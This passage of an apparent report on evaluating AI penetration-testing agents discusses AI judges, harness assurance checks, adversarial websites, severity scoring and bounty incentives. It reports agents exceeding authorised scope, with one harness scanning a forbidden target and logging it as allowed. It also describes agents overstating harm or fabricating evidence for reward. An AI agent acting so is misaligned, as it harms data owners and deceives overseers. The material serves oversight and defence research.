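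SABench wouldn't be enough for the clinic because its program doesn't check actions that only read information, so an agent could open all 10,000 records without triggering a violation. The program also accepts any authorised change, even a pointless one. The clinic has to include reading in its scope check and also use the removal test.

### AI models as judges of conduct

A program can compare record numbers with a list, but it can't easily judge whether an agent repeated a scan without good reason. In *PentestJudge*, Caldwell, Harley and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI models could answer such questions. Security experts broke the judging of an attack into a tree of smaller requirements, ending in yes-or-no questions about either what the agent had achieved or how it had worked. The models could search the attack's log, which averaged 138 tool calls per attack.

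The researchers compared 13 models with human experts on three attacks against a practice network. They used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both false alarms and missed cases. The best judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 0.83, while random answers scored 0.49. These models are old and three attacks are a small sample, so the scores are weak evidence of how well current models can judge.

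The models made different kinds of mistake as judges. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.86 when judging what the agent had achieved but only 0.50 when judging whether it had worked discreetly and safely, where GPT-4.1 scored 0.88. A reviewer may therefore gain more from using different judges for different questions than from asking the same judge repeatedly, especially since the models' answers changed little across five repeats.

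Some judges also missed forbidden actions. In several attacks, the agent had targeted an out-of-scope account. Weaker judges read a few of the tool calls, didn't see the account's name, and concluded that the agent had left the account alone. A text search would have found the name. Other judges invented requirements. For example, they failed an agent for scanning too little when the question was whether it had scanned too much.

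The clinic should let a program check the scope and use an AI judge only for questions that need interpretation. A person should review any serious accusation, since the automated judge in ScopeBench reported some violations that an expert rejected.

### Checks outside the model

*From Capability to Assurance in Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses*, by Joas Antonio dos Santos (September 2026), proposes a framework for making such checks routine. The framework places the responsibility on the harness, the software that runs a model and connects it to tools, and sets out five properties, each with a test.

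| Property | What the harness must do | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Have a program outside the model check the raw output behind each claim | Submit a plausible but fabricated record, which must not pass as proof |
| Claim reduction | Cut an overstated claim down to what the evidence supports | Submit a proved weakness with an unproved impact, which must stay in the report at a lower rating |
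| Severity | Calculate a rating from the evidence, and record demonstrated and potential harm separately | Submit two weaknesses of the same type with different demonstrated effects, which must get different ratings |
| Authorisation | Enforce a signed permission that the agent can narrow but never widen | Try expired permissions, altered permissions and forbidden targets |
| Log | Link the entries so that tampering shows | Remove, change and reorder entries |

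For a weakness like the clinic's, the checking program needs the record as its owner sees it and the same record as another user received it, so that it can compare their contents. It rejects the claim if both requests came from the same user or if the second page is only a login form. Another AI model's agreement doesn't count as evidence.

If the agent read one marker and then reported that "any patient can read all 10,000 records", claim reduction would help. The harness would keep only the part the agent proved, that a patient can read at least one other person's record. Deleting the whole claim would hide a real weakness from the clinic.

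Each log entry includes a hash calculated from its contents and the previous entry's hash, so changing an old entry breaks every link after it. Someone who controls the whole log could still rewrite it and recalculate all the hashes, so the framework also requires the harness to store hashes somewhere outside that person's control.

Dos Santos tested these ideas on NeuroSploit, a harness he developed, and disclosed this as a competing interest. He gave it full marks for evidence and claim reduction and partial marks for the other three properties. The harness correctly rejected altered permissions, but when the main target lay outside the permission, it scanned the target anyway and logged the scan as allowed. It also had no working way to deposit hashes externally.

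He awarded all the marks himself and gave far fewer to the four other systems he compared. A blank meant only that the material he reviewed made no claim about that property. His tests are useful evidence that a harness can perform some of these checks, but they don't show that NeuroSploit is better than the other systems, and he doesn't claim that they do.

### When a real weakness goes unproved

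NeuroSploit reported 27 weaknesses on one practice site. It confirmed none on another site, which was known to be vulnerable to SQL injection. SQL injection means typing text that the site's database runs as a command. The checking program required a repeatable difference between the site's replies to normal and malicious input, and the runs ended before any agent had produced one.

Zero was the correct result under the rules but an inaccurate description of the site. Strict evidence rules reduce false claims (α) and can increase missed weaknesses (β). Dos Santos didn't measure either rate across a range of sites, so these runs can't show whether the trade-off was worthwhile.

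A website can also mislead the agent. *ATOBench* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models against a deliberately vulnerable online shop, using 450 runs in matched pairs. In one run of each pair, a program between the agent and the shop altered some of the shop's replies but left its weaknesses unchanged. A run counted as a success only if the agent found valid evidence, reported the weakness and supported the report from its log.

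| Weakness | Success with true replies | Success with altered replies |
|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | 44.0% | 0% |
| Reading another shopper's basket | 45.3% | 40.0% |
| A login token that contains password data | 84.0% | 58.7% |

On SQL injection, agents that received altered replies took a median of 14 more actions than their counterparts, and nine more repeated actions, but none recovered the proof. A long log is therefore poor evidence of a thorough test. But the failures partly reflect how harsh the test was, since the program hid the proof every time it recognised an attack. One known way around this was to write the attack in an unusual encoding.

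The basket weakness is the same type as the clinic's. The program disguised the first two successful attempts and let the third through, so an agent that gave up after two would have missed the weakness. This supports letting the clinic's agent try more than once. It also shows why failed requests can look more wasteful in hindsight than they did at the time to an agent that had received false replies.

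The clinic can guard against a wrong verdict by checking its own server logs. If the server sent the marker but the agent saw an error page, the site is vulnerable even though the agent reported a failure.

### Working out the severity

The framework's ratings use CVSS, a standard that scores weaknesses from 0 to 10. It combines how easy an attack is with its effect on confidentiality, on the integrity of the data and on whether the system stays available. The framework then applies a cap:

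demonstrated severity = the smaller of the CVSS score and the cap

potential severity = the CVSS score

The cap is 6.9 if the agent only reached the weakness, 8.9 if it read data, 9.4 if it changed data, and 10 if it ran its own commands on the system or crossed into another system.

In dos Santos's example, a login page returns a database error that suggests SQL injection, but the agent extracts no data. An attacker could reach the page over the internet without logging in or getting anyone's help. Dos Santos describes the demonstrated score as low, capped at 6.9, and bases the potential score on an attacker stealing and altering all the data.

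Under CVSS, a weakness with no effect scores 0, however easy it is to reach. With the worst-case effects, the score is 5.2 for impact plus 3.9 for ease of attack, or 9.1.

| Effects entered into CVSS | Demonstrated | Potential |
|---|---|---|
| Only what the agent showed | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| The worst case | 6.9 | 9.1 |
| What it showed for one rating, the worst case for the other | 0.0 | 9.1 |

The formulas use a single CVSS score for both ratings, as in the first two rows, whereas the example seems meant to follow the third. That row is the most informative because it separates what the agent proved from what it thinks could happen. But the framework also requires evidence for every value in the score, and no one can provide direct evidence of a theft that hasn't happened. The potential rating therefore has to rest on an argument, and the report should label it as an estimate.

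At the clinic, an attacker needs a patient's login. The CVSS score is 4.3 if the clinic treats the exposure of one record as a small loss of confidentiality, and 6.5 if it treats the exposure of all the records as a serious loss. Reading the marker would then have a demonstrated severity of 4.3 and a potential severity of 6.5, while a mass download would score 6.5 on both.

### Rewarding restraint

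Suppose the clinic pays $1,000 for each point of demonstrated severity. The agent's owner earns $4,300 if the agent reads only the marker and $6,500 if it downloads everything, so restraint costs the owner $2,200. A developer who trains or ranks agents by the damage they show creates the same incentive without paying anyone. If the clinic pays for potential severity instead, both options earn $6,500, and downloading everything earns nothing extra.

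Some large reward programs already work this way. According to Google's *Our Rewards Philosophy*, a panel considers the most dangerous attack it can think of and raises the reward if the reporter missed a worse one. When the impact is in doubt, the panel pays the higher amount. Meta also pays for the maximum impact its own staff find.

HackerOne's *Detailed Platform Standards*, which guide many companies' programs, require testers to stop as soon as they find a weakness that exposes sensitive personal data. The weakness should still be rated critical if an attacker without special access could use it over the internet against a large share of users. A tester who finds a leaked password may log in but must then log out immediately, and the rating depends on what the password would have given access to.

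Researchers who show restraint can still earn less for it. Meta's *Mobile remote code execution* rules offer up to $300,000 for showing that an attacker can run commands on a phone app, but at most $120,000 for a crash that looks exploitable. The gap is reasonable because a crash is weaker evidence that the full attack would work, but it is harder to defend when the smaller demonstration already meets the standard of proof.

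Paying for potential severity creates a different temptation, because a tester can raise an estimate without doing more work. It also doesn't guarantee restraint. In the Kraken dispute, CertiK showed far more than it needed to. Its withdrawals continued for five days, as DL News' *Inside Kraken's 47-minute scramble to patch a $3m bug* reports. According to CryptoSlate's *CertiK reveals it found Kraken vulnerability and will return funds*, Kraken said CertiK then wanted to discuss a reward based on the damage the bug could have caused. Kraken's security chief objected to paying a speculative sum.

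Cutting back inflated claims wouldn't be enough to deter exaggeration, because an agent that overstates the harm risks only being reduced to what it could have claimed honestly. Suppose the clinic pays $1,000 per point of potential severity, and the agent can claim 10 instead of the true 6.5. If the clinic checks some reports and pays nothing for those it finds exaggerated, honesty earns more on average only when the clinic checks more than 35% of reports. The penalty should apply to unsupported statements and not to honest errors, or agents may start to understate real dangers.

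It is safer for someone other than the agent to set the potential rating. The owner has the best information but may prefer a low rating, because a high one costs more and looks worse. An outside reviewer could settle disputes, and Google's practice of giving researchers the benefit of the doubt also helps. At the clinic, a programmer can check the agent's estimate against the code.
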